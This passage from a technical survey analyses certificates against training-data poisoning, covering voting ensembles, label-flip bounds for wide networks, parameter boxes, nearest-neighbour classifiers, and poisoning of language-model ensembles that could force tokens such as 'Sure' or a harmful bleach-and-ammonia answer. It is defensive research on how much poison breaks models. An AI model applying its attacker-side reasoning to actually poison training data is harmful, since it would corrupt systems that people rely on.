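To handle Finite Aggregation, the calculation only needs to have the attacker allocate poison to buckets. The budget then limits the total over all buckets, and the poison available against model j is the sum over the buckets that feed it. This also removes the double counting in the per-sample certificate, because each model has a single b<sub>ij</sub> on each point, no matter how many poisoned buckets feed it.

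A run-off needs more constraints. For a class to win the second round, the votes the attacker controls must be enough for it to pass the runner-up in the first round and beat the predicted class head to head. For two rivals to eliminate the predicted class, each must close its own gap, and together they must close the sum of the gaps. A vote taken from the predicted class counts 3 towards that sum. Rezaei and colleagues use such conditions to certify single predictions with overlapping shards. Every successful attack satisfies these conditions, so a program that counts a point as broken whenever they hold may overstate the damage but cannot understate it.

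### Reported gains

Ooi tested 10,000 images each from CIFAR-10, GTSRB and MNIST, using the same type of convolutional network as Chen and colleagues. CIFAR-10 and GTSRB have 50 shards each, and MNIST has 1,200. The solver had up to 1,800 seconds per batch, and if it ran out of time, Ooi used its upper bound on the damage. The table gives certified accuracies.

| Dataset | Budget K | Voting rule | Per sample | Per batch | Points in a batch | Average time per batch |
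|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | plain | 46.30% | 54.34% | 400 | 547 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | run-off | 48.99% | 56.24% | 400 | 143 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | run-off, 16 models per shard | 52.79% | 58.41% | 500 | 95 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | overlapping shards, d = 16 | 48.16% | 52.86% | 40 | 356 s |
| GTSRB | 10 | plain | 75.40% | 79.43% | 1,000 | 1,498 s |
| GTSRB | 20 | plain | 51.16% | 53.98% | 250 | 32 s |
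| GTSRB | 20 | run-off | 53.24% | 57.94% | 250 | 43 s |
| MNIST | 300 | plain | 77.24% | 80.87% | 200 | 694 s |
| MNIST | 300 | run-off, 16 models per shard | 81.32% | 83.83% | 200 | 255 s |

Certified accuracy rose with batch size, as it did for the plain vote. On CIFAR-10 with the run-off, it went from 48.99% for single points to 52.80% for batches of 100 and 56.24% for batches of 400.

Overlapping shards beat the plain vote per sample but lost to it per batch, because their 800 base models made the program so large that Ooi had to use batches of 40. Each batch took about six minutes, so all 250 took roughly a day, compared with under four hours for the plain vote. Averaging 16 models within each shard avoids the larger program because the ensemble still casts only 50 votes.

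The thesis's headline improvement of 14 percentage points comes from CIFAR-10 at K = 20, and joint certification accounts for less than half of it (6.47 of 14.44 points). The plain vote, certified per sample, reaches 19.46%. Switching to the run-off with 16 models per shard raises this to 27.43%, still per sample, and certifying jointly raises it to 33.90%.

### How reliable are these figures?

The per-sample column is reliable. Rezaei and colleagues trained the plain CIFAR-10 ensemble 16 times and averaged 46.45% at K = 10, close to Ooi's 46.30%.

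With every R<sub>ij</sub> at 0, the printed program cannot produce a per-batch figure above the per-sample one, so Ooi's code must have solved a different program to get the per-batch column. Those figures may be sound if that program tracked all votes, but if it counted only votes for the predicted class, they are too high on all three datasets, which have 10 or 43 classes.

A comparison with Chen and colleagues gives some reason for concern. With the same dataset, number of shards and budget, joint certification gained 8.04 percentage points for Ooi but only 4.08 for Chen and colleagues. Assuming a clean accuracy of about 70%, it saved about 34% of Ooi's breakable correct predictions, compared with 17.8% for Chen and colleagues.

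Batch size does not explain the difference. Chen and colleagues removed all unbreakable points before forming groups of 50 to 200. Ooi's batches included every kind of point, so a batch of 400 contained only about 95 correct predictions that an attacker could break. A smaller group should help the attacker, because the same poison has fewer predictions to break. Yet even batches of 100, with about 24 such predictions, gave Ooi a relative saving of about 18%, which matches Chen and colleagues' best result.

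A better search may explain part of the gap. Ooi's solver was newer and spent almost six seconds on each breakable correct prediction, while Chen and colleagues allowed two seconds per breakable point. The two ensembles also came from separate training runs. But a program without rival classes would also produce a larger gain, and would be easier to solve. This is the explanation to check first, because the printed program has one margin per point and no rival classes.

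The exact result of Wang and colleagues weakly supports the same conclusion. They found that 41% of breakable correct predictions survive the worst attack at K = 1. Ooi's figures imply about 44% at K = 3 and K = 5, even though the batches of 1,000 gave the attacker extra freedom. This rise is surprising, but it doesn't prove an error, because the share need not fall steadily as the budget grows.

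On GTSRB, the run-off has exactly the same per-sample accuracy at all four budgets whether each shard has one model or 16. Rezaei and colleagues found differences of up to 6.6 percentage points between these ensembles, so Ooi may have entered results for the same ensemble twice.

Anyone with the base models' votes could test the certificates. For each batch, they would take the most damaging attack the solver found and count, with the full voting rule, how many predictions a rival could overturn. If the count exceeds the reported bound on the damage, the certificate is false. Passing this test would not prove the program correct, but solving the sound version on the same votes would give figures that don't need the test. Until someone does that, the 51.13% that Chen and colleagues obtained is a safer figure for the plain vote on CIFAR-10 than 54.34%, because their published program accounts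 for every rival.

### Base models that withstand some poison

Ooi tried nonzero intrinsic robustness only on half-moons, a toy problem whose two classes are interlocking crescents of points in a plane. The values of R<sub>ij</sub> came from the parameter bounds of Abstract Gradient Training. Ooi measured the share of the plane where the prediction provably stays the same, whether or not it is correct.

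With five shards of 10,000 examples and K = 20, this share was 78.58% with per-sample certification and 87.93% with joint certification. The printed program can produce a gain here because the number of flipped votes depends on how robust each model is at each point. Its answers are also valid, since counting every controlled vote as a flip can only overstate the damage.

More shards did not always help. When Ooi split a fixed total of 50,000 examples among the models, the joint figure fell from 93.41% for one model to 87.39% for five and 82.06% for ten. Each model had fewer examples, so a given amount of poison could change it more.

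Ooi reports that, for 20 shards and K = 20, 81.32% of the plane is certified when no model has any intrinsic robustness. This cannot be right as stated, because an attacker with K = 20 can poison all 20 shards and control every vote, so nothing can be certified. The most likely explanation is that the real budget was smaller.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues obtained intrinsic robustness on real images for attacks that flip labels but cannot add or alter images, so K counts flipped labels here. Their method, EnsembleCert, replaces DPA's assumption that one flipped label controls a base model with the number of flips needed to change the model's vote. For a test point, let ρ<sub>jc</sub> be the smallest number of flips in shard j that makes its model vote for class c, with ρ<sub>jc</sub> = 0 if it already does. The method finds the set of vote changes that alters the ensemble's prediction with the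 fewest total flips, and the certificate is one less than that total.

A direct search would have to consider every combination of votes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid this by asking only that a rival overtake the predicted class, even if some third class ends up with the most votes. In that case the prediction has changed anyway, so the cheapest attack over all rivals costs the same. At most three options then matter for each shard:

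- leave its vote alone;
- move it to the rival, which closes the gap by 2, or by 1 if the vote was for a third class;
- move a vote for the predicted class to whichever class is cheapest, which closes the gap by at least 1.

Choosing one option per shard at the lowest total cost is a multiple-choice knapsack problem. For each rival, a standard method solves it in time proportional to M².

In the earlier example, cat has 5 votes, dog has 3 and fox has 2, and we again use a plain vote in which cat wins ties. Suppose moving any cat model to fox takes two label flips, and every other change takes at least three. Four flips can move two cat models to fox, which gives fox 4 votes and leaves cat and dog with 3 each. No attack with three flips succeeds, so the certificate is 3, compared with 1 under the one-flip assumption.

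### Counting the flips a network withstands

EnsembleCert needs the numbers ρ<sub>jc</sub>, which are hard to calculate for an ordinary neural network. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' second method, ScaLabelCert, supplies them for extremely wide networks, which behave like simpler models that predict by comparing the test point with each training example. Write Q(x, x<sub>k</sub>) for the similarity that the network's design implies between the test point and training example k. With strong enough regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, every example has equal weight. For two classes with labels y<sub>k</sub> of +1 and −1, the prediction is the sign of

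$$\sum_{k} y_k\, Q(x, x_k).$$

Flipping a label reverses the sign of its term. The attack that needs the fewest flips starts with the largest term that supports the prediction and works down until the total changes sign. If the terms are 5, 3, 2 and −4, the total is 6, and flipping the first label brings it to −4. With more than two classes, finding the exact number of flips needed to reach a particular class is NP-hard, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds, which are nearly equal in their experiments.

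The ensembles that benefited most used a related type of model, trained by regression. On CIFAR-10, half of the correctly classified images provably withstood 219 label flips with ten shards and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the figures were 356 with 12 shards and 82 with 1,200. A model trained on a large shard withstands many flips, but DPA assumes that one is enough to change its vote. In very small shards, one flip often does change the vote, so EnsembleCert gives the same certificate as DPA.

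Fewer shards gave higher certificates when regularisation was strong, but more shards did better when Mohgaonkar and colleagues made it very weak. In some tests, the best number of shards was one. On the task of distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, a single model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a budget where the best ensemble had reached zero.

These proofs are exact only for infinitely wide networks, but they become more accurate for a real network as its width grows. The base models also used image features that another network learned without labels, which is safe only because this attacker cannot change the images.

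### Joint certification with flip counts

EnsembleCert works on one test point at a time. A joint version would need the flip counts ρ<sub>ijc</sub> for every test point x<sub>i</sub>, shard j and class c. The attacker would make a<sub>j</sub> flips in each shard j, at most K in total, and could make model j vote for class c on x<sub>i</sub> whenever a<sub>j</sub> is at least ρ<sub>ijc</sub>. This is tighter than a single number R<sub>ij</sub>, because a model that is easily pushed from cat to dog may be hard to push from cat to truck.

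Such a program would be valid but still too pessimistic. It would make the attacker use the same a<sub>j</sub> for the whole batch, but it would still let the attacker flip different labels within shard j for each test point. A real attacker has to choose one set of flips, and the ten that change one prediction from cat to dog may not be the ten that change another from ship to truck.

Removing this freedom would require variables for the individual labels. For the strongly regularised models behind the formula above, each score is a sum over labels, so linear constraints could express the problem. But CIFAR-10 would require 500,000 yes-or-no variables, one for each pair of training image and class, compared with 50 for the plain vote with 50 shards.

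Even the simpler program would be slower than EnsembleCert. With a single test point, the attacker can work out separately how many flips each vote change needs. In a batch, flips in one shard affect many predictions at once, so the knapsack method no longer applies. If one flip is enough to change any vote, the problem becomes joint certification for DPA, which is NP-hard.

Using ten shards instead of 50 would reduce the number of allocation variables, but each could take hundreds of values. There are about 1.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> ways to divide 200 flips among ten shards. It is also unclear how much joint certification would gain with so few shards. The attacker would benefit because different predictions would more often depend on the same shards, but those predictions might require different amounts of poison in each shard, which helps the defender.

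## Can a batch be certified when the model is not a voting ensemble?

The joint calculations for voting ensembles use a record of votes, which shows which shards each prediction depends on. A single model has no such record. Certifying its predictions jointly requires tracing the poison's effect through something else they all share, such as the training labels, the model's parameters or the training examples close to a test point.

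### One set of flipped labels for a wide network

In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) calculate the exact worst case for attacks that only flip labels, so here K is the number of flipped labels. Their calculation applies to infinitely wide neural networks, which are easier to analyse than ordinary networks because training hardly changes how they relate one input to another.

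The neural tangent kernel describes that relation. The gradient of a network's output at an input x lists how much a small change in each parameter would change the output. The kernel Q(x, x′) is the inner product of the gradients at x and x′, averaged over the random starting values of the parameters. When Q(x, x′) is large, a training step that raises the output on x also raises the output on x′. The kernel does not depend on the labels, so an attacker who only flips labels cannot change it.

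Sabanayagam and colleagues use a training loss under which such a network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM). This classical type of classifier gives each training example k a weight α<sub>k</sub> between 0 and a cap C, which the strength of regularisation determines. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the prediction for an input x is the sign of the score

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} y_k\,\alpha_k\,Q(x, x_k).$$

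Training chooses the weights, and three conditions describe the result completely:

$$\alpha_k = 0 \;\text{ if } y_k\,p(x_k) > 1, \qquad \alpha_k = C \;\text{ if } y_k\,p(x_k) < 1, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_k \le C \;\text{ if } y_k\,p(x_k) = 1.$$

Examples that the model fits comfortably get no weight, and examples that it fits badly get the full weight.

These conditions make an exact calculation possible because they let the attacker's problem be written as a mixed-integer program without approximation. Flipping labels changes the weights, so the attacker's problem includes training the model. Any labels and weights that satisfy the conditions are the result of training on those labels, so the conditions can replace the training. Three binary variables per training example record its label and which condition applies. Each remaining product multiplies a binary variable by a bounded number, and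 linear constraints can express such products exactly.

For one test point, the program finds the labels that push the score furthest towards the other class. For a batch, it adds one yes-or-no variable e<sub>i</sub> per test point, which is 1 if that prediction changes, and maximises their sum. The program has only one copy of the labels and weights, so the attacker has to use the same flipped labels for every test point. Several sets of weights may satisfy the conditions for the same labels, but they all give the same predictions, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing between them.

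### Why the gap can be larger than for votes

A small example shows how much this can matter. It has three training examples, all labelled +1, and regularisation strong enough to give each one full weight, so the scores depend only on the kernel values. Each of the three test points has a kernel value of 5 with a different training example and 1 with the other two, so every score is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7.

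Flipping one label changes the score of the test point closest to it to −5 + 1 + 1 = −3, while the other two scores fall only to 5. With K = 1, the attacker can change any one of the three predictions but never two, so the per-sample count is 0 and the joint count is 2. In a two-class voting ensemble, fewer than half of a batch of predictions that each won by one vote can survive one poisoned shard, because every base model has an equal vote on every point. A kernel gives nearby examples more influence, so different predictions can depend on almost separate parts of the training data.

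### Results and a plateau

Sabanayagam and colleagues tested graph neural networks. The experiments below used ten labeled training nodes from each of two classes, so K = 4 means flipping a fifth of the labels. The table gives the joint results for a standard graph convolutional network on papers linked by citations (Cora-MLb), linked political blogs (Polblogs) and randomly generated graphs. Each figure is the share of predictions that provably stay the same, whether or not they are correct.

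| Flipped labels K | Citation network | Political blogs | Random graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 73.2% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 42.4% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 42.0% | 48.0% |
| 4 | 43.6% | 42.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 43.6% | 42.0% | 40.8% |
| 6 | 41.6% | 42.0% | 34.7% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

On the citation network at K = 4, the per-sample certificates cover no predictions for any architecture tested, while the joint certificate covers 43.6%. On the real graphs, the per-sample figures were calculated on all unlabelled nodes and the joint figures on random samples of 50. This difference doesn't matter at K = 4, because if no node has a per-sample certificate, no node in a sample has one. At smaller budgets, part of the gap could come from the sampling.

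Between K = 3 and K = 6, the joint figures barely fall on the citation network and don't fall at all on the blogs. Sabanayagam and colleagues found this plateau for most architectures, though less clearly on some other datasets. They don't settle what causes it. They found that adding links to a graph can produce a plateau, but a neural network that ignores the links also showed one on the random graphs, where its figure was 43.8% at K = 3 and 43.4% at K = 4.

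One possible explanation is that the attacker can push predictions towards either class but not both at once. The training labels are evenly balanced, so a few flips give one class a majority. If the nodes are similar enough, almost all of them then receive that class. This breaks every prediction of the other class and leaves the favoured class untouched. The attacker can choose which class to favour, so any single node can be broken and the per-sample count is zero. The joint count would stay near the share of the smaller class, a little under half, until the budget is large enough to reverse both classes. Extra links make nodes more alike, which fits the finding about denser graphs. Checking whether the surviving predictions all belong to one class would test this explanation.

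If this explanation is right, the plateau comes from a conflict that a certificate for DPA cannot account for. DPA allows the same poisoned shard to push some predictions towards one class and others towards the opposite class, which an exact model of training rules out.

The comparison between architectures is less convincing. At K = 2 on the citation network, one architecture had the best per-sample result and another had the best joint result. Sabanayagam and colleagues take this as a reason to compute both certificates. But the joint results of these two architectures differ by 0.8 percentage points, with standard deviations of about 10.

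### The size limit for exact label certificates

The joint program has 3n + N yes-or-no variables for n training labels and N test points. On the citation network, with 20 labels and 50 test nodes, solving it took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days, while a per-sample certificate took seconds to minutes. Sabanayagam and colleagues put the limit at graphs with a few thousand nodes, only a few of them labeled. Their joint program also handles only two classes, and the version for more classes certifies one prediction at a time.

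Trying every attack seems feasible for 20 labels, although they describe it as infeasible beyond one or two flips. There are only 6,196 ways to flip at most four of the labels and 616,666 ways to flip at most ten. Training an SVM on 20 examples takes a few milliseconds, so retraining on every possible set of labels should take less than an hour. With more labels, the program becomes useful because there are too many attacks to try, but it also becomes slow.

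The guarantee is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a network whose narrowest layer has w neurons, the difference between its output and the SVM's shrinks in proportion to ln(w)/√w, with probability approaching 1 as w grows. Sabanayagam and colleagues do not specify the constants in this bound, so nobody can yet use it to calculate how wide a particular network has to be.

### A box around every model that poisoning can produce

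*Abstract Gradient Training* applies to ordinary finite-width networks. It computes an interval for each parameter that contains every value the parameter could have after training on poisoned data. These intervals form a box Θ. Ooi used such boxes to measure how much poison a base model withstands, but they can also certify a single model directly.

The calculation follows training step by step. In each step, training takes a small group of examples, called a mini-batch, works out how each one would change each parameter, and averages these gradients. To limit the effect of an arbitrary replacement, the method clips every gradient to lie between −κ and κ. If the attacker can replace K of the b examples, the average gradient for a given parameter is at most

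$$\frac{1}{b}\Big(\text{sum of the } b-K \text{ largest gradients} \;+\; K\kappa\Big).$$

The lower limit uses the smallest gradients and −Kκ. Suppose a mini-batch has four examples with gradients 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.2 for some parameter, with κ = 1 and K = 1. The clean average is 0.05. Replacing −0.2 with 1 gives an upper limit of 0.35, and replacing 0.3 with −1 gives a lower limit of −0.275. After the first step, the parameters are no longer known exactly, so each gradient also becomes an interval, and the box tends to grow with every step.

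The box is usually much too large, for two reasons. The calculation assumes the worst choice of examples to replace for each parameter separately, but a real attacker has to replace the same examples for all of them. It also allows K replacements in every mini-batch, although the attacker has only K in total.

Let e<sub>i</sub>(θ) be 1 if the model with parameters θ mislabels x<sub>i</sub>. A per-sample check looks for the worst θ in the box separately for each test point, while a joint check has to use one θ for all of them:

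$$\max_{D'} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i(D') \;\le\; \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i(\theta) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\theta \in \Theta} e_i(\theta).$$

A joint check removes the slack in the second inequality but not in the first. The slack in the first can be larger, as in the following example. Suppose a model with two parameters labels an input (u, v) positive when θ<sub>1</sub>u + θ<sub>2</sub>v is above zero. Clean training gives the parameters (1, 1), and the attacker can change them only to (−1, 3) or (3, −1). The table gives the scores of three test points, all of which should be labeled positive.

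| Test point | Clean model (1, 1) | Attack giving (−1, 3) | Attack giving (3, −1) | Corner of the box (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

Each attack breaks only one of the three points, so the other two always survive. But each parameter ranges from −1 to 3, so the box contains the corner (−1, −1). No poisoned dataset produces that corner, but it breaks all three points, so neither the per-sample check nor the joint check certifies anything. A joint check over a box helps only when two points break as the same parameter moves in opposite directions, for instance if one breaks when θ<sub>1</sub> is below 0 and another when it is above 2.

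*Abstract Gradient Training* notes that its boxes could support joint certificates with more computation, but it reports only per-sample results. Its experiments also show how loose a box can be. On a toy dataset with 128 examples and one flipped label, interval arithmetic took about two seconds and gave ten parameter intervals with a total width of 339.7. Calculating each parameter's exact range took 54 minutes and gave a total width of 15.3. Even with the exact ranges, some predictions that no flip could change remained uncertified, because the box still contained combinations of parameters that training could not produce.

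The interval version is fast enough for real networks, and training usually takes less than twice as long with it. For flipped labels on MNIST, it computed certificates in seconds, compared with about 20 hours for a DPA ensemble of 3,000 models, but DPA certified more predictions at every budget tested.

### The whole training run in one program

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, put the attacker's choices, every training step and the final model's errors on the test set into one mixed-integer program instead of using the box. One yes-or-no variable per training example records whether the attacker changes it, and one per test point records the final model's prediction. When the objective is the total number of test errors, the certificate is joint because the program contains only one poisoned dataset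 and one trained model.

Each attack the solver finds is an actual poisoned dataset, so anyone can train on it to confirm the damage. The joint program for DPA only identifies which shards to poison.

The drawback is that these programs are large. Sabanayagam and colleagues can describe the end of training with a few conditions per example and skip the steps in between, but only for infinitely wide networks. Sosnin and colleagues need a copy of the parameters for every training step. They also multiply unknown parameters by other unknown quantities, which makes the program harder to solve than the linear ones used for voting ensembles.

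Sosnin and colleagues used a single linear layer in all their experiments, with between 80 and 320 training examples. On a two-class toy problem with 100 training examples and 40 test points, the solver proved the exact worst case for up to five flipped labels within an hour. For six or more flips, it gave only a valid bound. They also search for attacks by retraining the model on many possible sets of flips. For up to about four flips, this search can cover every possibility and prove the exact worst case by itself, so the solver extended the exact results by about one flip.

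They compared the program with earlier methods that bound the reachable parameters, including the one in *Abstract Gradient Training*. Those methods certified 0% of the test points in every setting they tried, partly because each poisoned example matters more in a small dataset. Even an unfinished run of the exact program never gives a weaker bound than these methods do, because it starts from the same intervals.

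Both approaches certify one training run. They fix the starting parameters and the order of the examples, and they assume that a poisoned example takes the same position in that order as the one it replaces. A different random seed requires a new certificate.

### Voting by nearby training examples

Radius nearest neighbours is a classifier that needs no training run. Every training example within distance r of the test point counts as one vote for its label. Jia, Liu and colleagues found that this rule allows a joint certificate that takes almost no computation. They count an altered example as one change, and K follows that convention here.

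Altering one example can remove a vote for the predicted class and add a vote for a rival, so it narrows the vote gap by at most 2, compared with 4 in DPA.

For the joint certificate, they put test points into groups in which every point has a different predicted label. A training example has only one label, so deleting it can remove a supporting vote from at most one point in the group. The K deletions therefore have to be divided among the points. Suppose point i has a vote gap g<sub>i</sub>, and the predicted class loses ties. The attacker's K new examples can add at most K votes for a rival, so breaking the point also requires at least max(g<sub>i</sub> − K, 0) deletions. An attack can break a set S of points only if

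$$\sum_{i \in S} \max(g_i - K,\, 0) \;\le\; K.$$

The worst case comes from breaking the cheapest points first, so sorting the gaps replaces the integer program.

Suppose K = 10 and three test points have predicted labels cat, dog and fox, with gaps of 12, 14 and 19. Their per-sample certificates are 5, 6 and 9, so none is safe on its own. Breaking them takes at least 2, 4 and 9 deletions, respectively. The attacker can break the first two, which takes six deletions in total, but not all three, which takes 15. At least one of the three predictions therefore survives any attack.

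The certificate does not extend to the more common k-nearest-neighbours rule, in which only the k closest examples vote. Under that rule, an inserted example can push an existing voter out of the top k, so a prediction can lose votes without any deletion. This cannot happen with a fixed radius, because every example within the radius votes.

On MNIST, with 1,000 poisoned training images, joint certification improved the certified accuracy of radius nearest neighbours by 15.1%. The possible improvement is limited because a group can contain at most one test point per class (ten on MNIST, two in a two-class problem), and the attacker gets the full poisoning budget again for each group. The proof also assumes that each inserted example can vote on every test point in the group, for whichever competing class most helps the attacker at that point, although a real example has only one position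 and one label.

Using the distances between test points could remove some of this slack. If two test points are more than 2r apart, no training example lies within r of both, so no inserted or deleted example can affect both votes. Even if a group of such points shares a predicted label, the attacker would have to divide both insertions and deletions among them. The theorem of Jia, Liu and colleagues relies on labels and does not use these distances.

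### Dividing the budget among classes

Nearest-neighbour methods work much better when a pretrained network supplies the features. Jia, Liu and colleagues used features from CLIP, a model that maps images and their captions to nearby points, and improved the certified accuracy of k-nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10 by 43.0% at 500 poisoned images. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* uses such features to learn new classes from a few labelled examples. The attacker can alter those examples but not the pretrained model, and each altered example again counts as one change.

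The paper's classifier, LeFCert, typically has five classes with ten labelled examples each. For every class, it sorts the ten distances between the test input and the examples, discards the four largest and the four smallest, and adds up the remaining two. It then adds a term that compares the test input with a text description of the class, weighted by how far the examples lie from that description. It discards the extreme distances here too. LeFCert predicts the class with the lowest total.

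Discarding extremes limits what the attacker can do. Poisoning two of a class's ten examples can shift the middle of the sorted list by at most two places, so the sum of the fifth and sixth distances can rise at most to that of the seventh and eighth. This gives every class c a highest score U<sub>c</sub>(t) and a lowest score L<sub>c</sub>(t) after an attack on t of its examples. A prediction for class c is safe if, for every t from 0 to K,

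$$U_c(t) \;<\; \min_{c' \ne c} L_{c'}(K - t).$$

The joint version, LeFCert-C, lists every way to divide the budget among the classes, counts the test inputs that fail under each division, and takes the largest total. With five classes and a budget of 4, there are only 126 divisions, and the calculation takes about six seconds.

As printed, though, the algorithm uses only part of each division. It looks up how many poisoned examples the division assigns to the predicted class, then gives each rival class the entire rest of the budget. Even for the division that poisons nothing, it checks every prediction as if each rival class had four poisoned examples. The result is valid but looser than necessary. Using the number that the division assigns to each rival would also be valid and could certify more.

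The printed version also doesn't need the list of divisions. Whether a test input fails depends only on the number of poisoned examples in its own predicted class, so the attacker's total is a sum with one term per class, which a standard method can maximise. Avoiding the list would matter with more classes, since there are about 20 million ways to divide the whole budget when there are 20 classes and the budget is 10.

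In the paper's headline comparison, on small photographs (CIFAR-FS) at K = 4, LeFCert-C reaches a certified accuracy of 94% with joint certificates, while FCert, an earlier classifier that ignores the text descriptions, reaches 37%. LeFCert, the same classifier with per-sample certificates, reaches 90%, so the better classifier accounts for 53 of the 57 percentage points and joint certification for four. The gain from joint certification is larger on the other datasets, two of which are citation networks.

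| Dataset | Accuracy without poison | Per sample, K = 3 | Jointly, K = 3 | Per sample, K = 4 | Jointly, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 99% | 96% | 97% | 90% | 94% |
| Tiered-ImageNet | 99% | 85% | 91% | 71% | 85% |
| Cora | 72% | 37% | 46% | 24% | 41% |
| CiteSeer | 66% | 41% | 55% | 15% | 31% |

At K = 4, joint certification saves between 31% and 50% of the correct predictions that are individually breakable. One reason may be that each class's examples affect only that class's score, so an attacker who wants to raise the scores of several predicted classes has to divide the budget among them. At K = 5, both methods certify nothing, because five of a class's ten examples are enough to control part of the middle of its list. These figures come from a single draw of five classes and their labelled examples for each dataset, so the gain may vary considerably between draws.

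### What remains unrealistic about the attacker

All these methods improve on per-sample certificates by holding some part of the attack fixed across the whole batch. They differ in how much of a real attack they hold fixed, and the methods that hold all of it fixed work only on very small problems.

| Method | What the attacker must keep the same for all test points | Unrealistic freedom that remains | Largest joint results described here |
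|---|---|---|---|
| Exact label certificate | the flipped labels | none at infinite width | about 20 labels and 50 to 180 test nodes |
| Whole training run | the entire poisoned dataset | none | linear model, 100 training examples, 40 test points |
| Parameter box | one setting of the parameters | settings that no poisoned dataset produces | none reported |
| Radius nearest neighbours | the division of deletions within a group | inserted examples that vote differently on each point; a new budget for each group | MNIST, in groups of at most ten |
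| LeFCert-C | the number of poisoned examples in each class | different poisoned examples for each test input; the whole remaining budget for every rival class | 50 labelled examples in five classes |

None of these works reports a joint certificate for a deep network that learned its own features from poisoned data. The nearest-neighbour and few-shot methods can use deep features, but only if the attacker had no access to the data used to learn them. The parameter box is the only one of the five methods that handles ordinary deep networks, and joint certification cannot remove most of its slack. For image classifiers trained from scratch on tens of thousands of examples, the joint figures still come from voting ensembles. Proofs for these ensembles don't have to describe training because they make a pessimistic assumption about poisoned shards.

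## Can batches of generated text be certified?

A language model generates one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. An ensemble of language models can generate text this way by having its base models vote on each token and adding the winning token to the text before the next vote. Ghitu and Wicker certify text generated this way, both for single prompts and jointly for batches.

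Certificates for classifiers do not carry over directly to generated text, because the vote on each token depends on the tokens before it. The certificate for the fifth token assumes that the first four stay the same. If poison changes the second token, the base models vote on the fifth in a different context, and the recorded votes no longer apply. The smallest certificate in a stretch of text still covers the whole stretch. If the poisoning budget is too small to change any token in its original context, the first token stays the same. The second vote then has its original context, so the second token stays the same too, and so on to the end.

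A certificate against every change may also be stricter than necessary. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a model can word an answer in many ways, and most rewordings do no harm. In an example from Ghitu and Wicker, it doesn't matter whether cleaning advice begins with "You" or "To", but it matters very much whether it recommends mixing bleach with ammonia.

### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker therefore define two properties. Text is stable at budget K if no attack within the budget can change any of its tokens. It is valid if no such attack can make the ensemble produce a specified harmful text.

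To certify validity, the defender writes the harmful text as tokens t<sub>1</sub>, …, t<sub>T</sub>. For each position i, they give the base models the prompt followed by the harmful tokens before t<sub>i</sub>, and calculate how many poisoned examples it would take to make t<sub>i</sub> win the vote. This number is the token's validity radius. The context is fixed in advance, so the calculation does not depend on what the ensemble would have written.

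Ghitu and Wicker use the smallest radius of any token in the harmful text as the radius for the whole text. This is right for stability, where one changed token is a failure, but too cautious for validity. An attacker who wants a complete harmful phrase must force every token in it, so the largest radius is also a valid bound. Suppose forcing "mix", "bleach", "with" and "ammonia" takes 2, 3, 1 and 8 poisoned examples. The smallest radius is 1, but the attacker needs at least 8 poisoned examples to get the phrase.

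Validity covers only the harmful texts on the defender's list, so proving that an attacker cannot force "mix bleach with ammonia" does not rule out "combine ammonia and bleach".

### Targeted Partition Aggregation

Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA) computes a token's validity radius. It keeps DPA's assumption about poisoned shards. Suppose 20 base models vote on the first word of a reply, and the attacker wants "Sure", which has one vote. The attack that poisons the fewest shards always takes votes from whichever token is leading.

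| Votes moved to "Sure" | "Sorry" | "I" | "You" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Moving five votes ties "Sure" with "I", and moving a sixth puts "Sure" ahead. Moving four is never enough, so the reply is valid at K = 4 however ties are broken. The stability certificate is at most 1, because moving two votes from "Sorry" to "I" changes the first word.

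With V(c) for the votes of token c and t for the target, the radius is the smallest whole number q for which

$$\sum_{c \neq t} \max\big(0,\; V(c) - V(t) - q\big) \;\le\; q.$$

The left-hand side is the number of votes that other tokens must lose so that none stays ahead of the target once it has V(t) + q votes. Ghitu and Wicker's printed formula gives the target's final vote count, which is 6 in this example. Subtracting the target's original votes from that count gives the radius of 5.

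### One budget for a whole conversation

A user who receives dangerous advice may ask "Are you sure?" Ghitu and Wicker argue that the attack then succeeds only if the harmful answer persists through every turn. The attacker has to corrupt all the turns with one poisoned training set, which is harder than corrupting each turn separately.

Like the fraudster who needs a bank's filter to pass every payment in a chain, this attacker needs the attack to work on every turn. But the program that Ghitu and Wicker use maximises the share of prompts on which the attack works. For this attacker, all that matters is whether that maximum reaches 100%. If it is lower, at least one turn stays safe and the attack on the conversation fails. An attack that works on 95 of 100 prompts would succeed against 95 of 100 users who sent one prompt each, but it would fail against a single conversation of 100 turns.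 The experiments report shares over batches of 100 test prompts, so they measure attacks on separate users.

Short conversations may gain nothing from joint certification. With an odd number of shards and only two answers receiving votes, it can improve on per-sample certificates only with at least three predictions, so asking "Are you sure?" once, which gives only two predictions, would add no protection.

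The context for the second turn also includes the first answer. To certify that a harmful answer will not persist, the defender must therefore collect the second-turn votes with that answer already in the conversation. Once the answer is there, an attacker may need little additional poison to make the model repeat it.

### Joint certification adds little to stability

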